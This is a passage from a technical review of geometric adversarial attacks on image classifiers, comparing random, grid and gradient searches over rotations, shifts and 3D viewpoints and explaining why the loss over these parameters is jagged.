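Poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled AlexNet 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 99.4% of the time. The AlexNet figure, at least, is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the median object. The 75.5% transfer rate to YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, is more informative, because YOLOv3 correctly labelled 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly.

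### The comparison of gradients

Alcorn and colleagues then compared three ways of getting an object misclassified as a chosen label. For each of the 30 objects, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. They ran 50 trials of 100 steps for each label, starting every trial from the best of 300 random poses.

| Search method | Median share of trials that hit the target | Median highest probability of the target |
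|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite-difference gradients | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from the differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The random search first narrowed the depth to the most promising range, then drew a new pose at every step. The finite-difference search used an ordinary, fast renderer. The last method backpropagated through the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which computes approximate gradients.

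Alcorn and colleagues warn that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures. The differentiable renderer needed different light settings, which they tuned by eye until the pictures looked alike, and they had to subdivide the meshes by hand. But they report that finite differences were also more stable and effective in preliminary trials that used the differentiable renderer for both methods. This comparison is fairer because only the source of the gradient differs, but they did not publish its numbers.

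The 32% already includes a workaround for the renderer's noisy gradients. Alcorn and colleagues replaced the single rotation with a chain of 50 rotations followed by one shift, and backpropagated into all of them. Longer chains hit the target more often and in fewer steps. Part of the benefit may come from larger steps. If all 50 rotations turned about the same axis, each would receive the same gradient, and one step would turn the object 50 times as far as it would with a single rotation.

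They also tried six cameras at once, hoping that surfaces hidden from one would be visible to another. On the two objects they tested, the success rate fell instead, from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a cat.

Random search and finite differences were not compared on equal terms. The finite-difference search described each angle by its sine and cosine to avoid a jump at 360°, so it had nine parameters and needed 18 renders per step. Over 100 steps, it used 1,800 renders, while random search used 100. However, the target labels favored random search, because they were the ones random sampling finds most easily. It is therefore unclear whether the gap between 92% and 78% would narrow if both methods used the same number of renders.

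Much of the differentiable renderer's poor result is probably due to its approximate gradients. Alcorn and colleagues describe the loss as highly non-convex, so local maxima may contribute, but finite differences also follow the local slope of the same kind of loss, and they did well. Rotating a flat image is different, because the search does badly even though the gradient is exact.

Training a network on poses that fool it helped only with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues used random search to find 1,300 misclassified images of each object and added them to AlexNet's training data. The median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but for seven new objects of the same classes it was still 89.2%. They suspect that the network learned to recognise the plain grey background, or other features unrelated to shape.

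### ViewFool and distributions of viewpoints

Purchased 3D models do not match specific real objects. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) instead trained a NeRF on about 100 pictures of each object and moved the camera around the object. The six parameters again describe rotation and position.

ViewFool does not look for one worst viewpoint. It looks for a whole distribution p of viewpoints that maximises

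average loss over p + λ · entropy of p.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Without that term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single worst viewpoint. Dong and colleagues avoided this because nobody can place a real camera at exactly the computed angle, and because a NeRF differs slightly from the object it copies, so a single viewpoint may work only because of a flaw in the copy. Spreading out the probability also helps the search leave poor local maxima.

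The distribution is a bell curve in each parameter, squeezed to stay within the allowed range. The search adjusts its centre and width. NeRF rendering is differentiable, so backpropagation could in principle compute the gradient. Dong and colleagues found that this would take more than 300 GB of graphics memory for one 400×400 image with 128 points on each ray, so they estimated the gradient by sampling instead.

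Each step draws 50 viewpoints around the current centre, renders them and multiplies each one's loss by its offset from the centre. The centre then moves in the direction of the average of these products. Suppose the centre is at a yaw of 40° and there are only two samples, one at 30° with a loss of 1 and one at 50° with a loss of 3. The average is (−10 × 1 + 10 × 3)/2 = 10, which is positive, so the centre moves towards 50°. The estimate requires only the classifier's outputs. Unlike an exact gradient, it also reflects the loss several degrees away.

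An attacker could get around the memory limit. Each ray depends only on the camera and the scene, so the attacker could compute dL/dx′ once for the finished image, backpropagate through a few rays at a time and add up the results. This would require rendering the image a second time but would use little memory. The ViewFool experiments don't show whether the exact gradient would lead to better viewpoints than the sampled one.

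On 100 synthetic objects, ViewFool gave these rates of misclassification. "Spread" means λ = 0.01, and "no spread" means λ = 0:

| Images tested | ResNet-50, spread | ResNet-50, no spread | ViT-B/16, spread | ViT-B/16, no spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints drawn from the distribution | 88.79% | 92.01% | 82.14% | 85.02% |
| Central viewpoint, drawn by the NeRF | 98% | 96% | 92% | 91% |
| Central viewpoint, original object | 91% | 87% | 88% | 77% |

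The last two rows support using a distribution. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the drop from the NeRF to the original object was 14 points without the entropy term and 4 points with it.

Random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 53.98% of the time. Dong and colleagues call this "random search", but the figure is an average over 100 random viewpoints per object, whereas a search would keep the worst one. ViewFool used 50 viewpoints in each of 100 steps, or 5,000 per object. Since more than half of random viewpoints already cause an error, keeping the worst of 5,000 would very likely fool the network on nearly every object too. The experiment shows that ViewFool finds broad regions of viewpoints that fool the network, which random draws alone do not provide, but not that following a gradient is a better way to find a single such viewpoint.

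The viewpoints also caused misclassifications of real objects. Dong and colleagues photographed eight objects with a phone, ran the attack, and then filmed each object from around the computed viewpoint. For seven objects, ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the video frames. It made no errors on the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every angle.

ImageNet-V is a test set of 10,000 of the rendered images. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored 70% to 80% on natural viewpoints, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Networks trained on pixel attacks did not do well either, which fits the earlier results for rotations and hue shifts.

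The loss often has several peaks, so a single bell curve can't match all of them. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, plotted the loss of a ResNet-50 against yaw and pitch and found multiple separate regions of viewpoints where the loss was high. Their attack, GMVFool, fits a mixture of bell curves so that different components can settle on different peaks. They wanted varied viewpoints for training because a network trained against ViewFool's single region tends to overfit to that attack. GMVFool uses a faster kind of NeRF, but it too estimates its gradients by sampling, again to save memory.

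### Moving the scene or painting it

Most attacks that use differentiable renderers do not move anything. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RenderBender*, surveyed 28 works, of which 24 were attacks, and counted what each one changes. Some change more than one thing:

| Part of the scene | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Texture | 15 |
| Shape | 7 |
| Pose | 5 |
| Light | 2 |
| Camera or other sensor | 1 |

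Texture attacks paint a pattern on a surface, such as camouflage that hides a car from an object detector or clothing that hides a person. Hull and colleagues say these attacks dominate because research on adversarial examples began with flat images. Another reason is that texture gradients are as easy to compute as lighting gradients, since repainting a car moves no edges and doesn't change which part of the car each pixel shows. A texture also has thousands of separately adjustable values. A texture attack is therefore close to a pixel attack printed on an object, and its success is little evidence of how well gradient search works over a few pose parameters.

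Only two attacks in the survey change the lighting, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Zeng and colleagues. Hull and colleagues attribute the small number to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene. Shape attacks vary more. MeshAdv moves the vertices of a mesh through the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, and another attack adds rain or snow to a scene to cause errors in a network that estimates motion.

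Hull and colleagues discuss three attacks on pose, all of which got their best results without backpropagating gradients through a renderer. Zeng and colleagues used finite differences for rotation and position, Alcorn and colleagues got their highest hit rate with finite differences, and ViewFool uses sampling.

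## How far does gradient search fall short of the worst case?

When an attacker can rotate and shift a picture, gradient search misses most of the errors that a plain grid search finds. Engstrom and colleagues measured the difference with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Within the limits of 30° and about a tenth of the image's width, the attacks left these accuracies on networks with standard training:

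| Dataset | Untouched | One random draw | Gradient, 200 steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid, 775 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

Running only the gradient attack on the CIFAR-10 network would give a robust accuracy of 62.69%, when the worst-case accuracy is at most 2.80%. The gradient attack achieved 27% of the grid search's reduction in accuracy on MNIST, 33% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet. Ten random tries achieved 35%, 81% and 63%, with far less computation.

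Searching a finer grid seems to lower accuracy only a little further. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml refined the same grid from 775 to 7,500 points, with ten values for each shift and 75 angles (*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, 2019). On nine kinds of network trained to withstand rotations and shifts, accuracy fell by another 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Gradient search therefore probably falls short of the worst case by slightly more than the table suggests.

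### Why ten random tries do so well

Engstrom and colleagues counted how many of the 775 grid points cause each image to be misclassified. Most images are misclassified at only a few points, but a significant fraction are misclassified at 20% or more of them. Ten random draws will include at least one successful setting 89% of the time if 20% of the allowed settings cause misclassification, but only 10% of the time if 1% do.

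For the CIFAR-10 network, one random draw of the transformation settings causes an error on 39% of images. If every image had a 39% chance of failing on each draw, accuracy after ten draws would be below 1%. Accuracy was actually 20.13%, so the failure rate varies between images, and many fail at only a small share of settings. A gradient search that could reach those settings would be most useful on these images.

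The most damaging settings often combine a rotation with a shift, so a search over angles alone would miss many errors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.17% under a grid search over shifts alone, 24.71% over angles alone and 2.80% over both together. On MNIST, the figures were 89.80%, 70.98% and 26.02%.

### Two hundred steps against one random draw

Engstrom and colleagues report the results for one random draw and for the gradient attack in separate tables, and do not discuss them together. For these three networks, both tables give identical accuracies on untouched images and under the full grid, so they almost certainly describe the same networks.

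Comparing gradient search with a single random draw shows a more basic weakness than comparing it with worst-of-10. The search starts from a random point, so its 200 steps should improve on a random draw. On ImageNet, they lowered accuracy by only 0.27 points more than a single draw did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 1.76 points higher after the gradient attack than after a single draw. Following the gradient clearly helped only on MNIST, where it raised the error rate from 5.77% to 20.16%.

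The picture changes with the way the network was trained. "Pixel attacks" in this table means training on pixel attacks, and "random transformations" means training on random rotations and shifts within the attack's limits:

| Dataset and training | Untouched | One random draw | Gradient | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel attacks | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
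| CIFAR-10, pixel attacks | 80.21% | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, random transformations | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, random transformations | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, random transformations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel attacks is the clear exception. The gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 33.24%, 25 points lower than a random draw did. This drop was 63% as large as the grid's, but ten random tries still lowered accuracy further.

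However, pixel training did not make gradient search reliable in general. On the MNIST network trained the same way, the gap between the gradient attack and the grid was 80 points, the largest in the comparison.

In the last row, the network did slightly better under the gradient attack than on untouched images. It had trained on rotated and shifted images with black borders, and it also handled random transformations better than untouched images. Compared with random transformations, the gradient attack lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, while the grid search lowered it by 36.

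### What the loss looks like

To find out why the gradient attack did so badly, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many local maxima, many of them low, so a search can stop at a peak where the network still gives the right label. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where there is almost no slope to follow. Mądry and colleagues' searches in pixel space also ended at many different peaks, but those peaks had about the same loss.

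The plots cover very few images, with one surface per dataset in the main text and four more per dataset in the appendix, or 15 in all. The paper does not count the peaks or report their heights. Each surface also leaves out the vertical shift, so some points that look like peaks may not trap the actual search, which can also change this third parameter.

A more convincing test would repeat the pixel experiment in the three-parameter space. It would start thousands of searches on each of several hundred images, record each search's final loss, and compare it with the highest loss on a fine grid. This would show how often searches get stuck and how far below the grid's highest loss they end.

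The angles that fool a network provide firmer evidence. Engstrom and colleagues marked which angles of the rotation-only grid caused an error on 50 random images for each network. For many images, these angles formed several separate intervals. Suppose a network is wrong at 6°, right at 12° and wrong again at 20°. The margin, meaning the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, is then positive at 6° and 20° but negative at 12°, so it must have at least two peaks between −30° and 30°, however smooth the curve is.

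An attacker needs to reach only one interval of wrong angles, so having several separate intervals does not by itself prevent an attack. The peaks that hinder the attacker are the low ones that lie entirely within a stretch of correct angles, and a chart of right and wrong answers cannot show them. The charts show that many images have several peaks, while the loss plots suggest, for a handful of images, that many peaks are too low to cause an error.

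Yang and colleagues drew the same kind of chart for 100 random CIFAR-10 images and several trained networks. The wrong angles were more fragmented for networks trained on both untouched and transformed images than for those trained only on transformed images. Training therefore partly determines how hard the angle is to search, as the exception on CIFAR-10 also suggests.

### Maps of a rotating object

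In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) rendered 3D objects with the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, varied the camera's azimuth (its angle around the object) and elevation, and recorded the probability that a network gave to the correct class. In one example, a small change of azimuth lowered the probability that Inception-v3 gave to "teapot" from 100% to almost 0%.

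The two-parameter maps show how confident four networks were on a chair and a cup. Inception-v3 was very confident over large regions, but some of these regions contained small areas where its confidence collapsed. Hamdi and Ghanem call these areas "traps". The traps were more noticeable on the chair, which has the more complicated shape.

Such a trap is hard for a gradient search to find. Where the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the loss is almost flat, so its slope indicates little about a trap several degrees away. A random search does not need a slope. If a trap covers 6° of a full turn, one random azimuth has a 1 in 60 chance of landing in it, and 100 random azimuths have an 81% chance of landing in it at least once.

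These maps are related evidence rather than a second test of rotating a flat picture, because turning an object brings new surfaces into view and the renderer draws each view from scratch instead of interpolating between the pixels of an existing image. A network's confidence can evidently change sharply without that interpolation.

There are few maps here too, because testing 100 values for each of two angles takes 10,000 renders. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore developed a method that starts from one viewpoint and expands a box around it while the network stays confident. They used gradients to improve the boundaries of these boxes, not to attack the network. Networks with similar accuracy differed in their robustness to viewpoint, and Inception-v3 was more accurate than ResNet-50 but less robust. A few maps of one network therefore don't reliably show how robust another network is.

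### Would a better-run gradient attack succeed?

Part of the shortfall may come from details of the attack that Engstrom and colleagues did not report, such as which position it returns. Grid search counts an image as broken if any of its 775 settings causes an error, but a gradient attack that returns only its last position ignores any errors it passed on the way. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that this happened, because the attack left accuracy 1.76 points higher than a random draw did. If the attack had counted every error, including any at its random starting point, only chance could have produced a gap in that direction, and with 10,000 test images chance would rarely produce one above 1.4 points. This assumes that the starting points came from the same range as the random draws.

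Counting every error would have required no extra runs of the network, since the attack had already run it at each position. It would have lowered the 62.69%, though the published figures are not enough to tell by how much.

Step size is another possible weakness. Yang and colleagues, who follow the same paper, use steps of 0.3° and 0.03 pixels, half of one hundredth of each full range. Steps of that fixed length could still cross the whole range. But if the steps were proportional to the slope, a search on a nearly flat surface would barely move, and the network's accuracy would be about the same as under a random draw. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures fit that explanation. However, the same attack did much better than a random draw on the CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel attacks, so the steps were large enough to be useful in at least that case.

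A fair comparison also depends on the number of starts. Worst-of-10 tries ten random points per image, while the gradient attack may have started from only one. Running gradient search from those same ten points and counting every error, including any at the starting points, would lower accuracy at least as much as worst-of-10. Evaluators of pixel attacks often use restarts and report them. For example, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) runs a 20-step attack on small pictures of clothing from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image.

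Restarts would still not make the comparison fully fair, because the gradient attack already used far more computation. With the same number of forward passes, random search would have had 200 tries instead of ten.

### What restarts change

The appendix of *TSS* contains a direct test of restarts, with rotation as the only parameter. It compares random search with PGD on ordinary networks, using 10, 20, 50 or 100 starts. For random search, a start is simply one random angle. These are the accuracies left with the fewest and the most starts:

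| Dataset and limit | Random, 10 | PGD, 10 | Random, 100 | PGD, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 27.2% | 16.4% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 31.6% | 25.2% | 21.6% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 47.8% | 39.6% | 40.0% | 37.0% |

With ten starts, PGD was stronger than ten random tries on all three datasets, which partly counters the finding of Engstrom and colleagues. Following the gradient from ten random angles found errors that the angles alone missed. But this comparison favors PGD, because each start requires several passes through the network and each random try requires only one. If a start takes ten steps, ten starts need at least as many passes as 100 random tries. Random search with 100 tries is stronger than PGD with ten starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the two are practically equal on ImageNet.

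Additional starts helped PGD very little. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 100 starts lowered the model's accuracy under attack by 2 points, compared with 10 points for random search. One possible reason is that most searches climb to the same few peaks in the loss. *TSS* suggests another reason, that a search for the highest loss can pass through a region where the model misclassifies the image and stop outside it.

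Gradient search can also fall short on transformations other than rotation. When *TSS* varied only the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, by up to 40%, PGD left 50.8% of them correctly classified after 100 starts, while random search left 44.4%. Interpolation cannot explain this failure, because a brightness change moves no pixels. But adding even one parameter can give PGD the advantage again. When contrast could also vary, PGD left 11.8% correctly classified and random search left 21.0%.

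A grid search can still find errors that both methods miss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, ran one on a CIFAR-10 network released by the *TSS* project, again with rotations up to 30°. It left accuracy at 66.4%, three points below the 69.4% they list for the project's own attack. This gap is far smaller than the 60 points Engstrom and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but this network had been trained specifically to resist rotations, and the search covered one parameter instead of three.

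With restarts, gradient search thus comes reasonably close to the worst case when only the angle varies. *TSS* allowed only whole-pixel shifts, which have no gradient, so it did not test whether restarts also help when the attack changes the angle and two shifts together.

### S-PGD as an attack

Yang and colleagues confirmed that grid search finds more errors than gradient search for rotations and shifts. Their gradient method, S-PGD, is ordinary PGD on the angle and the two shifts. They mainly used it to produce training images, but an appendix also tests it as an attack. These are average accuracies for networks trained on images that S-PGD had transformed (SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers):

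| Dataset | Untouched | S-PGD | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.06% | 95.46% | 87.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.87% | 65.56% | 37.87% |

S-PGD lowered accuracy by 7% to 11% as much as the grid did. Two other ways of training with S-PGD gave similar results. With one of them, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 71.11% to 65.01% under S-PGD and to 33.40% under the grid.

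These results are a harsh test of S-PGD because Yang and colleagues attacked only networks that had trained against it and could have learned to resist it. They report no S-PGD figures for networks with standard training, on which the grid lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.11% to 9.52%.

The search was also short. For training, S-PGD takes five steps from a random point, with step sizes of 0.3° for the angle and 0.03 pixels for the shifts. If the attack used the same settings with a fixed step size, it could move at most 1.5° and 0.15 pixels along each axis from its starting point, making it little more than a random draw with a small correction. The experiment confirms that a short gradient attack badly overstates robustness, but it is weaker evidence of what a long, well-tuned one could do.

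### Vision transformers and CLIP

Engstrom and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare gradient search with grid search on vision transformers or CLIP-type models. The closest recent result is the 2026 test on the aircraft landing system, where gradient search over the roll angle did no better than random search.

Earlier work shows that newer networks still have damaging settings that a search can find. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with GeoRobust, a method that uses only the network's outputs. It divides the box of allowed settings into smaller and smaller boxes and concentrates on the most promising ones. Rotations were limited to 20°, shifts to 22.4 pixels and scaling to 10%. The accuracy of a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches fell from 81.4% to 41.2%, and that of one with 32-pixel patches fell from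 75.6% to 23.4%. The most robust of the 18, a large transformer called BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%.

Wang and colleagues also compared random search with a grid, though only on a ResNet-50. For rotations, shifts and scaling together, random search reduced accuracy to 49% and the grid reduced it to 46%. For rotations alone, both reduced it to 58%. With enough tries, random search can come close to the grid on a large network, although it tends to fall behind as the number of transformation parameters grows.

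Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested shifts on open-CLIP, a public counterpart of CLIP, and on DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They cut slightly different crops from a larger photograph, so real scenery entered at the edge instead of a black strip. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same after a random shift, and how often it stayed the same after the worst one:

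| Network and shift size | Random shift | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| open-CLIP, 1 pixel | 94.44% | 85.37% |
| open-CLIP, 9 pixels | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2, 1 pixel | 97.60% | 93.45% |
| DINOv2, 9 pixels | 95.87% | 84.16% |

At nine pixels, the worst shift changed open-CLIP's label on 35% of images, while a random shift changed it on 9%. A search that did no better than a random draw would therefore miss nearly three-quarters of the images whose label some shift can change. Whole-pixel shifts this small are few enough to try one by one, so finding the worst one doesn't require a gradient. Gradient search has not been tested on these models for finer shifts combined with rotations.

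## Why is the loss over transformation parameters so jagged?

Engstrom and colleagues showed that the loss has many low peaks, but their plots do not show what causes them. The sampler may cause them, because it blurs the image by an amount that depends on the fraction of a pixel by which the image shifts. Distance may also matter, since even a small rotation moves the outer pixels well past the neighbours used to compute the gradient. The classifier may also react erratically to small movements. With only three parameters, a search has few ways to leave a low peak once it reaches one.

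Experiments on shifts have confirmed that the classifier has a large effect on the jaggedness and that the sampler has some effect. The roles of distance and the number of parameters are still mostly inferred, as is nearly everything about rotations.

### How interpolation changes sharpness

Bilinear interpolation blurs an image because it averages neighbouring pixels. We can calculate how much it blurs by considering a long row of pixels where the brightness at pixel n is cos(ωn). The frequency ω is the angle by which this wave advances at each pixel. The finest possible pattern alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so its frequency is π. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels have a frequency of π/4.

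Shifting the row by a fraction a of a pixel replaces each value with

(1 − a) cos(ωn) + a cos(ω(n + 1)).

This adds two waves of the same frequency, with heights 1 − a and a, that are out of step by the angle ω. The sum is another wave of that frequency. By the law of cosines, its squared height is

(1 − a)² + a² + 2a(1 − a) cos ω = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − cos ω).

The original wave had a height of 1, so this is the squared gain, the factor by which the shift multiplies the squared height:

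| Pattern repeats every | Quarter-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 8 pixels | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 16 pixels | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Shifting an image by a whole pixel leaves every pattern intact. A half-pixel shift hardly changes broad shapes, but it erases the finest stripes because each new value is the average of one light and one dark pixel.

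Random noise contains all frequencies equally, so cos ω averages to zero and the noise keeps a fraction 1 − 2a(1 − a) of its variance, which is one half for a half-pixel shift. If the image moves half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, each new value is the average of four pixels and a quarter of the variance remains.

An image that slides sideways therefore loses and regains sharpness once per pixel, or six times between −3 and 3 pixels. If a classifier depends on fine texture, its loss may rise and fall once per pixel too.

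Rotation weakens this effect. In a rotated image, each pixel moves by a different amount, so some areas are sharp while others are blurred. A rotation of about 2° is enough to spread the fractions evenly between 0 and 1 in a 32-pixel-wide image. Noise then keeps 4/9 of its variance on average across the image, and a further shift changes which areas are sharp without changing that average much. The overall ripple should therefore be strong for pure shifts and weak over most angles between −30° and 30°. The sharpness of any single detail, such as a cat's eye, still varies with the shift.

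### False peaks in image registration

Image registration is the task of finding the shift or rotation that best lines up two pictures, such as two brain scans. An attacker faces much the same search problem.

Interpolation can make a bad match look better. Two unrelated noise images, each with a variance of 1, have a mean squared difference of 2 at every whole-pixel shift. When one image moves by half a pixel in both directions, interpolation reduces its variance to 0.25 and the difference falls to 1.25. A program that minimises the difference would treat every such shift as an improvement, although the images have nothing in common.

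*Interpolation artifacts in sub-pixel image registration* (2009) traces the problem to the energy of the interpolated image, which is the sum of its squared values. Some widely used interpolation methods create several local optima in this energy. These optima can carry over to the usual similarity measures, including squared differences and correlation, unless other terms cancel them.

Mutual information, which measures how well the brightness of one image predicts that of the other, has the same weakness. *Interpolation artefacts in mutual information-based image registration* (2000) describes sudden changes in mutual information wherever the pixel grids of the two images line up. These changes create local extrema that obstruct the search, but slightly resampling one image beforehand can make the function much smoother.

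Registration thus shows that an ordinary sampler can create false peaks, but not that the sampler causes the peaks in an attacker's loss. Blur is bound to affect a registration score, which compares pixel values directly, whereas a classifier could in principle ignore the blur.

### How soon the gradient goes out of date

The corner of a 32-pixel image is about 23 pixels from the centre, so one degree of rotation moves it by 0.4 pixels. The same rotation moves the corner of a 299-pixel image by 3.7 pixels. The gradient of bilinear interpolation uses only differences between neighbouring pixels, so on the larger image it is no longer accurate at the corners after about a quarter of a degree, when they have moved almost one pixel.

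Suppose the corner shows grass whose light and dark blades repeat every four pixels. The slope of a pixel's brightness then reverses with every two pixels of movement, which takes 5° of rotation on the small image and about half a degree on the large one. If the attack's step is a hundredth of the range, or 0.6°, one step on the large image can move the corner past a complete reversal.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues make the same criticism of bilinear sampling in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019). They point out that differences between adjacent pixels do not capture the larger changes a transformation causes, particularly when it also shrinks the image. Their alignment tests found the right transformation from more distant starting points when the sampler drew on a wider neighbourhood.

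Registration by gradient descent also works only within a limited distance of the correct alignment. *Analysis of Descent-Based Image Registration* (2013) studies the region of shifts from which descent is guaranteed to succeed. Outside this region, the search may end in a false minimum. Smoothing the images removes some of these minima and enlarges the region, which is consistent with fine detail causing the slope to reverse so soon.

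The geometry is certain, but its effect on attacks is an inference that the results for rotations and shifts only partly support. On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did hardly better than one random draw, as expected if the gradients were stale. But the attack did no better on CIFAR-10, where a step of 0.6° moves the corner of the image by only a quarter of a pixel. The distance pixels move therefore cannot by itself explain the failure on small images. A more direct test would be to run the attack on the same photographs at several sizes, with networks trained for each size.

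The distance that parts of the image move can make the loss jagged only if the classifier responds to that movement. If a network gave exactly the same scores wherever the grass was, the contributions from all the blades would cancel, however quickly each one changed.

### Aliasing inside the classifier

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records the response at each position. If the image moves one pixel to the right, so do the responses. If every layer worked this way and the network averaged the final responses over all positions, shifting the image would change the output only through effects at the image's edges.

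Most networks break this property because they discard positions to save computation. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second response. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max-pooling, which divides a row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair. The row

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one pixel, the same pattern becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. The average response doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the pattern has only moved. This is aliasing: the spacing of the samples is too coarse for the detail in the row.

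Zhang's remedy is to take the maximum at every position and blur the result before discarding half of it. The first row becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the second becomes 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both rows average 0.75.

Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that if a feature map (the grid of one filter's responses) contains no detail too fine for the sampling, the sum of the samples does not depend on the object's position. Otherwise, only shifts by a multiple of the total stride are sure to leave the sum unchanged. InceptionResNetV2 has a total stride of 60, so only one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts is a multiple of it both horizontally and vertically.

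They measured the effect with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks. In one test, they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. This changed the label predicted by one version of ResNet-50 29% of the time. In another test, they moved the crop taken from the full photograph by one pixel, and the label changed 14% of the time. For another version of ResNet-50, the figures were 20% and 6%. The crop test is more representative, because the networks had not trained on small pictures surrounded by black. Even 6% is a lot, given that the one-pixel shift was fixed and not chosen to cause an error.

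The sensitivity builds up through the layers of the network. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time with early layers, and more often with deeper ones.

Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10 isolate the classifier even better. He shifted the images by whole pixels to avoid interpolation and wrapped pixels around the edges so that none were lost. A VGG network gave two random shifts of the same image the same label 88.1% of the time. Adding his strongest blur before each downsampling raised this to 98.1%. Training on randomly shifted images without the blur raised it to 96.6%, and combining the two raised it to 98.8%.

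On ImageNet, the strongest blur tested raised a ResNet-50's agreement by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6 points.

For shifts, the classifier's contribution to the jaggedness is well established. Bilinear interpolation copies pixel values exactly when an image shifts by a whole number of pixels, so any change in the loss from one whole-pixel position to the next must come from the classifier or the edges of the image.

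### Kinks from the network's own units

Besides aliasing, another source of bumps in a classifier is the ReLU function, which many networks use. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit has a kink where its input crosses zero. Between these kinks, the network's scores are a linear function of the pixels. The network therefore divides the space of images into many regions, each with its own linear formula.

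Suppose the margin for a wrong label is flat as an image begins to rotate. At 3°, one unit switches on and adds 2 per degree to the margin's slope. At 5°, another switches on and subtracts 5 per degree. The margin rises from 3° to 5° and then falls by 3 per degree, so two units are enough to make a local maximum. A real network has many thousands of units, though most of the changes in slope they cause will be too small to stop a search.

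A rotation or shift also moves the image a long way through this space. Shifting the handwritten "1" from the earlier example by one pixel moves the image about seven times as far, in Euclidean distance, as a pixel attack limited to 8/255 can. A longer path usually crosses more regions. This argument follows from how networks are built, but it does not show how many of the crossings create peaks high enough to matter.

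Evidence from other transformations suggests that a classifier can produce sharp changes without a sampler. Hamdi and Ghanem's maps of freshly rendered objects contain small areas where confidence collapses. In the *TSS* experiments, gradient search on brightness alone did worse than random search.

### One sampler, different classifiers

On CIFAR-10, gradient search did no better than a random draw against the network with standard training, but did much better than a random draw against the network trained on pixel attacks. Both tests used the same images, limits and sampler, so the classifier must affect how well the search works.

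A less dramatic comparison supports the same conclusion. Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes random crops, which expose the network to shifted images. Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks without the crops. On those networks, the gradient attack lowered accuracy more than a random draw did, by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet.

The comparison does not show that the sampler is harmless. Training on pixel attacks teaches a network to ignore small changes in pixel values. Such a network may ignore much of the sampler's blur as well as the fine detail that causes aliasing, so its loss would become smoother whether the blur or the aliasing had made it rough. Pixel training also does not always help, since the gradient attack still missed most errors on the MNIST network trained this way.

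### Do three parameters leave too few ways up?

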